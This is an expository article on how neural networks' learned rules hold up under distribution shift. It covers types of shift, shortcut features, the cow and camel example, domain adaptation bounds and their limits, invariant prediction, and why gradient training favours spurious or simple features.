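# How Well Neural Networks' Learned Knowledge Survives Distribution Shift: Vision, Other Networks and Language Models

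## What distribution shift is and why it can undo what a network has learned

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it later receives, in a test or in use. Most test scores in machine learning depend on there being no such difference. A neural network can do well on new photographs from the collection it was trained on and badly on photographs of the same things from another camera, country or year. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

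A failure like this has two possible explanations. The network's internal encoding of the scan may lack information about the disease, in which case more data on the disease might help. Or the encoding may contain that information, but the last step of the network computes the answer from something else. A small correction to that step might then help.

### Training, testing and the parts of a network

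A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and computes an output, such as "cow". In training, developers supply examples with known labels $y$, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong each answer is. Over $n$ examples the average loss is

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

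Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, and ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Developers want a low average loss over the whole population that the examples came from. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that nobody has the whole population, so developers use ERM to minimise the loss on a sample and hope that the result carries over.

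Developers check what a network has learned by measuring test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples not used in training. They usually split one collection at random into training and test examples, so both come from the same source. Such test data are in-distribution (ID), which many papers write as "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). A domain is a single source or condition of collection, such as one hospital, camera or drawing style.

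*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to illustrate a drawback of shuffling data. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would look alike. That destroyed the information about what stays the same from writer to writer, which one needs to predict how a model will do on a new writer.

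A network's earlier layers turn the input $x$ into a list of numbers, the representation $\Phi(x)$. The last step, the readout $w$, turns those numbers into an answer, so that $f(x)=w(\Phi(x))$. In many image classifiers, the readout is a single linear layer that computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each class, and the answer is the class with the highest sum.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's representation without changing the network. If the probe can predict a label, the representation contains information about that label in a form a simple classifier can use. Researchers often score probes by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

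### Kinds of shift

A distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the probability of each combination of input and label. One can factor it in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

The common types of shift differ in which factor changes.

| Type | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$, the mix of inputs | $P(y\mid x)$ | The training set has photos of cats and dogs, the test set cartoons of them |
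| Label shift | $P(y)$, how common each label is | $P(x\mid y)$ | A disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same |
| Concept shift | $P(y\mid x)$, what the label means | $P(x)$, in the strict version | The same soft drink goes by different names in different parts of the United States |
| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of the groups in the data | The distribution within each group | A land-use classifier faces a test set with a larger share of African satellite images |

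*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, describes the data as a mixture $P=\sum_d q_d P_d$, where $P_d$ is the distribution in domain $d$ and $q_d$ is that domain's share. In subpopulation shift, only the shares change. In the paper's satellite example, a model reached 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa, so its overall score depends heavily on the mix. The paper separately treats domain generalisation, a harder setting in which the test domains do not occur in training, such as a hospital that contributed no scans.

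The label "OOD" does not specify which of these things has happened. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about agents that learn by trial and error, where the starting state, the observations, the dynamics of the environment or the reward may each have changed. Not every shift does harm. Koh and colleagues chose their datasets partly because accuracy fell on them, and they left out others where it did not fall appreciably, including one on object recognition in driving scenes from different locations. A benchmark built this way cannot be used to estimate how often shift causes harm.

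Dealing with distribution shift requires some assumption about how the data changes. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" swap. Nobody could detect this change from unlabelled pictures, and no training method could prepare for it. Theoretical guarantees, such as the domain adaptation bound on a model's error in a new domain, therefore depend on how the old and new distributions relate.

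### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A core feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in every setting of interest, while a spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Both correlations are real in the training data. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past, so calling a correlation spurious is a judgement about data outside the training set. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists other names researchers have used for the problem, including shortcuts, dataset bias and simplicity bias.

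Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on OOD data. Of the rules that fit the training data, only some also work on new data from the same source, and only some of those work on data from elsewhere. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training images are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. The network could solve this task equally well by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the objects.

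No random split of the original images could have exposed this, because all three rules would pass on any such split. The definition also depends on what a person thinks the task is. Someone who wanted a position detector would be satisfied with the network. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature, and this dependence on the person's view may be one reason.

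Models larger and newer than the small networks of 2020 still have this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 spurious correlations that lead to errors in large vision-language models, which take both images and text. In one example, a model mistakes a person walking with ski poles for someone skiing.

### Cows and camels

Arjovsky and colleagues use a thought experiment about cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. In a version with invented numbers, a network trains on 1,000 photos, half of cows and half of camels. Of the cows, 95% stand on grass, and of the camels, 95% stand on sand. The training set therefore has 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 475 camels on sand and 25 camels on grass.

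One rule for telling cows from camels is "grass means cow, sand means camel". Another goes by the animal's shape. Because legs and humps are sometimes hidden, the shape rule is right only 90% of the time, but that rate is the same on any background.

| Test photos | Grass rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 95% | 90% |
| Backgrounds random | 50% | 90% |
| Backgrounds swapped (95% of cows on sand, 95% of camels on grass) | 5% | 90% |

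ERM chooses the grass rule over the shape rule because it makes fewer mistakes on the training photos, 50 rather than 100, even though it is the worse rule everywhere else. Testing on a random split of the photos would also favor the grass rule. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, would have revealed the problem, because the grass rule gets all 25 cows on sand wrong.

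In this example, a network that uses both cues cannot do better than one that uses only the background, at least if the mistakes about shape are independent of the background. When the two cues disagree, the background is right about 68% of the time, so the most accurate way to combine them is to always follow the background, which gives the same answers as the grass rule.

With these numbers, the core feature is less reliable than the spurious one, so it is fairly easy to explain why ERM relies on the spurious one. But ordinary training can rely on a shortcut even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 synthetic examples of 300 numbers each. One number was the label itself. Another was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of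 the time, on a scale ten times as large, and the rest were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, worse than a coin toss, even though the input still contained the label.

### How the rule can break while the labels stay the same

The cow and camel case can be a covariate shift rather than a concept shift when $x$ is the whole image, even though the link between grass and cows has changed. A person would label a clear photo of a cow on a beach "cow", and would have given the same photo the same label in the training set, so $P(y\mid x)$ is the same for every image $x$. $P(x)$ has changed, because photos of cows on sand used to be rare and are now common.

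The background is only one part of the image, and the probability of a cow given that part is an average over all the images that share it:

$$P(\text{cow}\mid\text{grass})=\sum_{x\ \text{with grass}}P(\text{cow}\mid x)\,P(x\mid\text{grass}).$$

The first factor in the sum stays fixed, but the second changes with the mix of photos, and the average changes with it. In training, 475 of the 500 grass photos (95%) show cows. That share is 50% with random backgrounds and 5% with swapped backgrounds.

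This argument works only if the image determines the label. Dive into Deep Learning notes that covariate shift holds whenever the label is a fixed function of the input, even if the label causes the input, as an animal causes its picture. If some photos are too blurred to show the animal, the background is the best evidence of the label. $P(y\mid x)$ for those photos then changes with the mix of animals and backgrounds, so the shift is no longer purely covariate. The types of shift also overlap, since the move from grassy cows to sandy cows is a subpopulation shift too if the sizes of the four groups change but the distribution within each group does not.

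In principle, covariate shift can be corrected by weighting each training example by how common it is in the new data relative to the old. For random backgrounds, each group should make up 25% of the data, so the 50 exceptional photos get a weight of 10 and the other 950 a weight of about 0.53. The weighted error is then 50% for the grass rule and 10% for the shape rule, so ERM selects shape. This works only because the training set contains exceptions. If it had no cows on sand, there would be no such photos to weight. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) likewise explains that under pure covariate shift, the ERM solution is also the robust one if the training data cover every possible input, which real datasets do not.

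### What it means for knowledge to survive

Suppose the network represents each photo with just two numbers: $g$, which is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand, and $s$, which is $+1$ for a cow-like shape and $-1$ for a camel-like one. The readout with the lowest cross-entropy (the usual loss, which rewards well-judged probabilities) on the training mix computes the log-odds of "cow" as roughly $2.9g+2.2s$. Because the weight on $g$ is larger, the background always decides the answer. On swapped photos the network is right only 5% of the time, yet $s$ is as informative as before, and a readout that used $s$ alone would score 90%. Whether this network's knowledge of cows "survived" depends on which of three things one means.

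- The answers stay right: the network, with its own readout, is still accurate on the new data.
- The representation still separates the classes: a fresh probe, trained on representations of the new data, can tell cows from camels.
- A probe trained earlier still works: the pattern it found in the old data also separates the classes in the new data.

The answers can fail while the separation holds, as in the example. A probe trained earlier on photos with random backgrounds would have learned to read $s$ and would still score 90% on the swapped photos. One trained on the original mix would have learned the same weights as the readout and would fail with it. So the failure of an old probe is weak evidence that information has gone, since the probe itself may be at fault. For this reason, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in their study of language models, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, train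 and test their probes on reworded or misspelt statements.

A fresh probe could score 95% on the swapped photos by learning "sand means cow", even if $s$ had vanished from the representation. To test whether shape is still there, the probe has to be trained on data in which the background does not predict the label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) did this with balanced groups in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. For some networks that misclassified every image in the worst group, a simple probe could still recover the core feature with high accuracy. When a fresh probe fails, the result is harder to interpret, since the information may be present in a form too complicated for that probe.

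The two-number example assumes that the network keeps the core feature, because it puts $s$ in the representation, but how often real networks do this is an empirical question. In the theoretical analysis in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ERM learns core features well only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. In the cow and camel example, shape gives the wrong label 10% of the time and background 5%, so a real network trained on that data might never have encoded shape properly.

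Different kinds of evidence test different senses in which knowledge can survive a shift. New test sets, most trials of training methods and reports from hospitals measure whether the network's answers are still right. "Accuracy on the line", the pattern in which OOD accuracy rises in step with ID accuracy across many models, also concerns answers. Fresh probes and retrained last layers test whether the network's representation still separates the classes, while studies that carry a truth probe from one kind of text to another test whether an old probe still works. A network's accuracy can therefore fall at a new hospital while its representation stays intact, and a probe's success there would not make the network's diagnoses any safer to use.

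## Theory of transfer: when a rule learned on one distribution works on another

Learning theorists usually study distribution shift with two domains. The source domain supplies labelled training data, and the target domain is where someone wants to use the learned rule. The results below differ mainly in how they assume the two domains are related.

### The domain adaptation bound

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proved an upper bound on target error for tasks with two possible labels. The bound applies to rules from a class $\mathcal H$, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the shares of source and target inputs that a rule $h$ gets wrong, and let $\varepsilon_S(h,h')$ and $\varepsilon_T(h,h')$ be the shares on which $h$ and another rule $h'$ give different labels.

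The $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence compares the domains by how often rules in the class disagree:

$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|\varepsilon_S(h,h')-\varepsilon_T(h,h')\big|.$$

To compute it, one measures how often each pair of rules disagrees in each domain, finds the pair whose rates differ most between the domains, and doubles that difference. The result lies between 0 and 2. Finite samples cannot give an accurate estimate of the more obvious measure, which compares the probability of every possible set of inputs in the two domains. That measure also counts differences that don't affect any rule in the class.

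The other ingredient is the rule $h^*$ with the lowest combined error in the two domains. Its combined error is $\lambda=\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h^*)$. The bound is then

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\lambda .$$

The proof takes three steps. If $h$ is wrong about a target input, either $h^*$ is wrong about it too or the two rules disagree:

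$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h,h^*).$$

The definition of the divergence limits how much more often they can disagree in the target than in the source:

$$\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)\le\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}.$$

And wherever they disagree in the source, one of them is wrong:

$$\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*).$$

Combining the three gives the bound. Suppose the learned rule has a source error of 5%, the divergence is 0.6, and $h^*$ is wrong 1% of the time in each domain, so $\lambda$ is 2%. The learned rule and $h^*$ then disagree on at most 6% of source inputs and at most 36% of target inputs, so the learned rule is wrong on at most 37% of target inputs.

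Labelled source data are enough to estimate the first term. The divergence requires only unlabelled inputs from both domains. One trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each. If the best such classifier does no better than chance, the divergence is 0, and if it is always right, the divergence is 2. A value of 0.6 corresponds to 65% accuracy. (Strictly, this classifier has to come from the class of disagreements between pairs of rules in $\mathcal H$.)

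Estimating the joint error $\lambda$ requires target labels, and as Ben-David and colleagues remark, anyone with enough of those would not need to adapt a source classifier. Most later bounds also contain a term that cannot be estimated. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) includes a table in which 16 of 24 entries have such a term.

Even the divergence is hard to compute exactly. Finding the best linear domain classifier is computationally intractable, so researchers use an approximate one. A weaker classifier underestimates the divergence, which can make the calculated upper limit too low.

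The full theorem also includes a term for the limited number of unlabelled examples. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory on Amazon product reviews, using linear classifiers with a VC dimension (a measure of how flexible a class of rules is) of 1,601 and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews per product type and 95% confidence, the term is about 9.7, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews per product type.

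They left this term out because their unlabelled samples were large, and tested only whether the theory predicted the right trend. The task was to classify reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target. They treated $\lambda$ as negligible because words of praise and complaint carry over from one product to another. For book and DVD reviews, the estimated distance from the target alone was well above 1/2, so the calculated limit on target error was too high to be informative. But more distant sources gave higher target error, so the distance was still useful for comparing sources.

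### Why a ceiling does not predict the error

The 37% is only an upper bound on the target error. Exchanging the domains in the same proof gives a lower bound of 5% − 30% − 2%, which is below zero, so any target error from 0% to 37% is compatible with the three numbers.

The cow and camel example shows how uninformative the ceiling can be. If the class contains only the grass rule and the shape rule, and mistakes about shape are independent of the background, the two rules disagree on 14% of the training photos, 50% of photos with random backgrounds and 86% of photos with swapped backgrounds. Half the divergence is therefore 36 points for random backgrounds and 72 for swapped ones. The shape rule has the lowest joint error, with 10% in each domain, so $\lambda$ is 20%.

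| Test photos | Rule | Source error | Half the divergence | $\lambda$ | Ceiling | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds random | Grass | 5% | 36% | 20% | 61% | 50% |
| Backgrounds random | Shape | 10% | 36% | 20% | 66% | 10% |
| Backgrounds swapped | Grass | 5% | 72% | 20% | 97% | 95% |
| Backgrounds swapped | Shape | 10% | 72% | 20% | 102% | 10% |

On swapped photos, the ceiling is almost equal to the grass rule's actual error but far above the shape rule's. In both tests, the grass rule has the lower ceiling even though it makes many more mistakes. The divergence and $\lambda$ are the same for every rule in the class, so the ceilings differ only in source error. Choosing the rule with the lowest ceiling would therefore select the same rule that ERM would already choose.

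### Where the source data give no guidance

Methods that see only source data cannot prevent some target errors. Zhao (2026) gives a short proof in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. Suppose some region of inputs occurs in the target but never in the source. Imagine two target domains with the same inputs, whose labels are opposite in that region and identical elsewhere. The source data are the same in both cases, so a learner produces the same rule for both. Any prediction the rule makes in that region is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other.

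If cows on sand are missing from the training photos and make up a quarter of the target photos, the rule's errors on them in the two imagined domains add up to 25% of all target photos. The rule is therefore wrong on at least 12.5% of target photos in at least one of the domains. Labeling a cow on sand as a cow requires an assumption about how labels extend to new photos. The assumption seems obvious to a person, but the training data do not contain it. A network may happen to extend its rule as a person would, but the training data cannot confirm this.

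The same problem can arise even when the domains are almost indistinguishable. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) alternates source and target points along a line, with every source point labelled 0 and every target point labelled 1. The rules are thresholds, which assign 1 to points left of some position and 0 to points right of it. Two thresholds disagree only on the interval between them, and any interval contains at most one more point from one domain than from the other. With 1,000 points in each domain, the divergence is therefore only 0.002. Yet a threshold that fits the source perfectly gets at least 999 of the 1,000 target points wrong.

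This does not contradict the bound, because $\lambda$ is 0.999 in the example, but nobody could discover that without target labels. Covariate shift also holds, since no point has different labels in the two domains. The paper proves that no algorithm without target labels is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and a small divergence, or under covariate shift and a rule that works well in both domains.

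Reweighting rescued the shape rule in the cow and camel example, but the same paper describes pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data where reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and badly damages it on the other.

Stronger assumptions about the two domains make adaptation possible, but Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, which are often much cheaper. In a more recent approach, which *From Approximation to Emergence* calls testable learning with distribution shift, the learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and must either return a rule with low target error or reject the target sample.

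### Making two domains look identical inside a network

The bound suggests improving transfer by learning a representation $\Phi(x)$ that has the same distribution in both domains, which would make the divergence measured on that representation zero. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) aim for this by training two networks against each other. One is trained to predict an input's domain from its representation, and the other is trained to learn a representation that prevents this while still predicting the source labels. However, changing the representation also changes $\lambda$ and can increase it.

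*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 otherwise. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 otherwise. The rule "answer 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" labels every input correctly in both domains.

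Now let the representation add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains become evenly spread between 0 and 1, so the divergence is zero. But the source input −0.2, with label 1, and the target input 1.8, with label 0, both become 0.8. Whatever answer a readout gives at 0.8 is wrong for one of them. The same is true at every other point, so for every possible readout,

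$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T=1.$$

A readout that makes no mistakes in the source is wrong about every input in the target.

With interval rules on the original inputs, half the divergence was 1 and $\lambda$ was 0. After the alignment, half the divergence is 0 and $\lambda$ is 1, so the ceiling on target error for a rule with no source error is still 100%. The alignment only moved the problem from the divergence, which unlabelled data can reveal, to $\lambda$, which they cannot.

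The target labels can still be recovered from this representation. A fresh probe trained on target data would learn "answer 1 below 1/2" and be right every time. But no single readout works in both domains, because the representation no longer distinguishes −0.2 from 1.8. So a fresh probe's success in a new domain does not imply that some readout could both fit the network's training data and give the right answers in the new domain.

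A different alignment avoids this failure. Suppose the representation still adds 1 to source inputs but replaces each target input $x$ with $2-x$. Both domains are again evenly spread between 0 and 1, but now the label is 1 above 1/2 in both, so one readout is right everywhere. Unlabelled data gives no reason to prefer this representation to the harmful one, because both align the domains perfectly. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) reports a similar result, that the quantity many of these algorithms minimise can be as low as possible while the target error is arbitrarily bad.

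If a label is more common in one domain than in the other, perfectly aligning their representations guarantees errors. Suppose 50% of source inputs and 90% of target inputs have label 1. If the representation has the same distribution in both domains, any readout predicts 1 equally often in both. It cannot match both 50% and 90%, so its two error rates add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers imperfect alignment, but in this example it gives a weaker lower bound of about 7% on the sum.

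They also trained DANN on three collections of digit images in which the proportions of the ten digits differ. On four pairs of source and target collections, target accuracy rose in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, even as source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, and they saw similar declines on datasets they had deliberately unbalanced. But the digit collections also differ in how the images look, so the main experiment does not show that the differing proportions caused the decline.

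### Rules built on the causes of the label

With several source domains, one can look for a relationship that stays the same in all of them. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) explain why a rule based on the direct causes of the label should have this property.

As an illustration, suppose rainfall $R$ raises the level $L$ of a river, and a gauge gives a reading $G$ of that level:

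$$L=R+\varepsilon,\qquad G=L+\eta .$$

All quantities are measured as deviations from their averages, and the independent quantities $R$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ have variances of 1, 1 and 0.1. Predicting the level from rainfall gives a mean squared error of 1, while predicting it from the gauge gives about 0.1, so ordinary training would favour the gauge if it could use only one of the two. If the gauge is then replaced by a faulty one whose readings have the same spread but no connection to the river, the gauge rule's error rises to about 3.9, which is worse than always predicting the average level (2.0). The rainfall rule's error stays at 1, and would do so even if rainfall became twice as variable.

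The argument is short. In a causal model, each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and some noise. An intervention on the gauge or the rainfall replaces the equation for that variable and leaves the equation for the river alone. The distribution of the river level given its direct causes is therefore the same in every environment. Peters and colleagues prove this for linear models under conditions that can easily fail:

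- The rule has to include all the direct causes. Leaving one out, or using an indirect cause in its place, can break the invariance.
- Nothing may intervene on the label itself. Opening a sluice that drains the river would violate this.
- The noise must have the same distribution in every environment and be independent of the causes. A hidden common cause can violate this, for example warm weather that both brings rain and melts snow into the river.
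- No feedback loop may run through the label.

They mostly assume that there are no hidden common causes, though they extend the result to some cases with hidden variables.

The reverse inference, from invariance to causation, is weaker because a relationship can hold in every observed environment without being causal if the environments did not vary in the right way. If they are all identical, even the gauge rule will hold in all of them. Peters and colleagues therefore test every set of variables for invariance and keep only the variables that appear in every set that passes. In gene-knockout data, some relationships between pairs of genes clearly changed under intervention. For others, they could not reject invariance, which is weaker evidence than showing that the relationship did not change.

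Invariance also does not guarantee that a rule is accurate. While the gauge works, the rainfall rule has ten times the squared error of the gauge rule, so the gauge rule is the better choice for someone who can be sure the gauge will keep working.

Image recognition does not fit this argument neatly because an animal causes its picture, which makes the input pixels effects of the label. To use the idea, a network would have to learn a representation whose relationship to the label stays the same across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues designed a training method called invariant risk minimisation to find such a representation, although hidden confounding is an objection to it too.

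### From guarantees to trained networks

The domain adaptation bound holds for every rule in the class at once, and the causal argument holds for any rule built on the right variables. Neither depends on how the rule was found. The guarantees are therefore general, but for the same reason we cannot use them to predict which features a network will rely on after training.

Puli and colleagues' linear model shows that this leaves out which rule training produces. A rule that used only the input containing the label would have made no errors on the training or test data, so $\lambda$ was zero, and the causal argument does not count against such a rule. Training still put too much weight on the shortcut. Explaining why requires a theory of the training process, including the loss and how the algorithm adjusts the weights.

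## Theory of training: why networks learn spurious features

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm computes how the average loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates these changes from a small random batch of examples. The weights start at or near zero, and even the first step can favour a spurious feature over a core feature that always predicts the correct label.

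### One step from zero

Take a linear model with two inputs and a label $y$ that is 1 or −1. The core input is always right but weak, with the value $0.2y$. The spurious input is 1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. The model computes $f=w_c x_c+w_s x_s$ and predicts the sign of $f$. Its loss is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yf})$, which is cross-entropy for two labels. When both weights are zero, $f$ is zero for every example, and the first step changes each weight by

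$$\Delta w_i=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb E[y\,x_i],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For the core input, the product $y\,x_i$ is always 0.2. For the spurious input, it averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The weights become $0.1\eta$ and $0.45\eta$, so the spurious input gets 4.5 times the weight of the core input.

On any example, the core input now moves the score by $0.02\eta$ towards the right answer, and the spurious input moves it by $0.45\eta$ towards either the right or the wrong answer. The spurious input therefore always determines the prediction, so the model is right 95% of the time and would be right 5% of the time if the correlation reversed.

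A rule that used only the core input would make no mistakes, but the first training step depends on each input's average product with the label, which combines how often the input is right with how large it is. The same is true in the linear model of Puli and colleagues. Their shortcut was right 90% of the time and was ten times as large as the input that contained the label itself, so its average product with the label was 8, against 1 for that input.

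In the two-input example, longer training corrects the model's reliance on the spurious input. Once the model fits the majority of examples well, their losses are small, and the misclassified 5% contribute most of the gradient. The core weight then grows until it exceeds the spurious one. With a learning rate of 1 and every example used at each step, this takes roughly 600 steps, and accuracy stays at exactly 95% from the first step until then. A developer who stopped training when accuracy levelled off would therefore keep a model that still relies on the spurious input.

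### Statistical and geometric skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why classifiers use spurious features they don't need. Earlier explanations assumed that the core feature either predicts the label only partly, like shape in the cow and camel example, or is more complex than the spurious one. To exclude both explanations, they studied linear classifiers on easy tasks. In these tasks, the core features determine the label, have the same distribution in every domain, and are independent of the spurious feature for a given label. The spurious feature is a separate part of the input and takes only two values in training. They proved that two kinds of imbalance in the data can still make classifiers fail on such tasks, and that classifiers do not fail when both are absent.

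Statistical skew is an imbalance in numbers. It occurs when the examples that fit the spurious correlation outnumber the exceptions, and it affects any classifier that trains for a finite time. Suppose the core input equals the label and the spurious input, again 1 or −1, matches it with probability $p$. Nagarajan and colleagues used the exponential loss $e^{-yf}$, which behaves like the logistic loss late in training. The spurious weight stops changing when the pull of the majority equals the pull of the exceptions:

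$$p\,e^{-w_s}=(1-p)\,e^{w_s},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_s=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $p=0.95$ this is 1.47. The spurious weight never returns to zero, but it shrinks relative to the core weight, which grows roughly as the logarithm of training time $t$ (the number of steps times the learning rate). The spurious weight is 24% of the core weight at time 1,000 and 11% at time 1,000,000. Nagarajan and colleagues similarly proved that, for all their easy tasks without geometric skew, reliance on the spurious feature falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

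To isolate this effect in neural networks, they made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in the first copy and disagreed with it in the second. They then duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Duplicating images doesn't move any data point, so it can only add statistical skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature in a two-class version of MNIST and in CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes.

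Geometric skew occurs when a rule that uses only core features needs much larger weights to fit the whole training set than to fit just the exceptions. Weight size matters because, if training continues indefinitely on data that a linear rule can separate, gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A classifier's margin on an example is its score in the direction of the right label.

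Suppose there is one core input and one spurious input, and the spurious input equals $y$ in the majority examples and $-y$ in the few exceptions. The core input is $0.2y$ in the hardest majority example and $y$ in every exception. A classifier that uses only the core input needs a weight of 5 to give the hardest example a margin of 1. The max-margin classifier uses both inputs because it can then reach the same margin with smaller weights, 1.67 on the core input and 0.67 on the spurious one. It classifies every training example correctly. But if the spurious input is $-y$ in an example as hard as the hardest majority one, the margin is 0.33 − 0.67, which is negative, so the classifier gets it wrong.

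Let $r$ be the size of the core-only weights that fit the exceptions, divided by the size of those that fit all the data. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that when the spurious input is 1 or −1, the max-margin classifier gives it a weight between $1-2\sqrt r$ and $1/r-1$. If $r$ is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. If $r$ is close to 1, the weight is close to 0. Real data tend to have a small $r$ because the weights needed to fit images grow with the number of images. They measured this growth on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but did not prove it. They suspect the weights grow because larger samples contain more hard examples.

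The max-margin classifier isolates geometric skew because it depends only on where the data points are, not on how many copies of each there are. When it was trained to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, its accuracy on data with the spurious correlation reversed fell steadily as that correlation became stronger in training.

Giving extra weight to photos of cows on sand corrects statistical skew. But it has the same effect as adding copies of those photos, which does not move the max-margin boundary. Geometric skew therefore remains after reweighting if the model can fit every training example and training continues long enough.

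### Simple features crowd out complex ones

Linear models cannot show what happens when the core feature requires a boundary that is curved or in several pieces. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a feature's complexity as the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to predict the label as accurately as the feature allows. A linear feature and a "5-slab" feature both predict the label perfectly, but they differ in complexity. The linear feature needs one piece, with one label on each side, while the 5-slab feature needs four because its labels alternate across five regions.

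In one experiment, researchers trained networks on inputs with one linear feature and many slab features. To test which features the networks used, they shuffled a feature's values across examples, which destroys its relationship to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced predictions to chance, while shuffling all the slab features changed nothing, including the networks' confidence, even when there were 249 of them. The same networks were able to learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy on them when the linear feature was absent.

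The networks relied on the linear feature even when this made them less accurate. When it could predict the label only 95% of the time and the 7-slab features were always right, the networks used the linear feature alone and scored about 95% on test data. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and two other training settings did not change this.

In an image version, each input was an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photo, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photos.

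The first gradient step may explain why. In a 3-slab feature, examples with one label have the value 0 and examples with the other are split evenly between −1 and 1, so the average product of the feature with the label is zero and a linear model would give the feature no weight. Shah and colleagues proved a corresponding result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on a linear feature, a 3-slab feature and noise. After training, the network's weights on the 3-slab feature remain about as small as they were at the start, while its weights on the linear feature are larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

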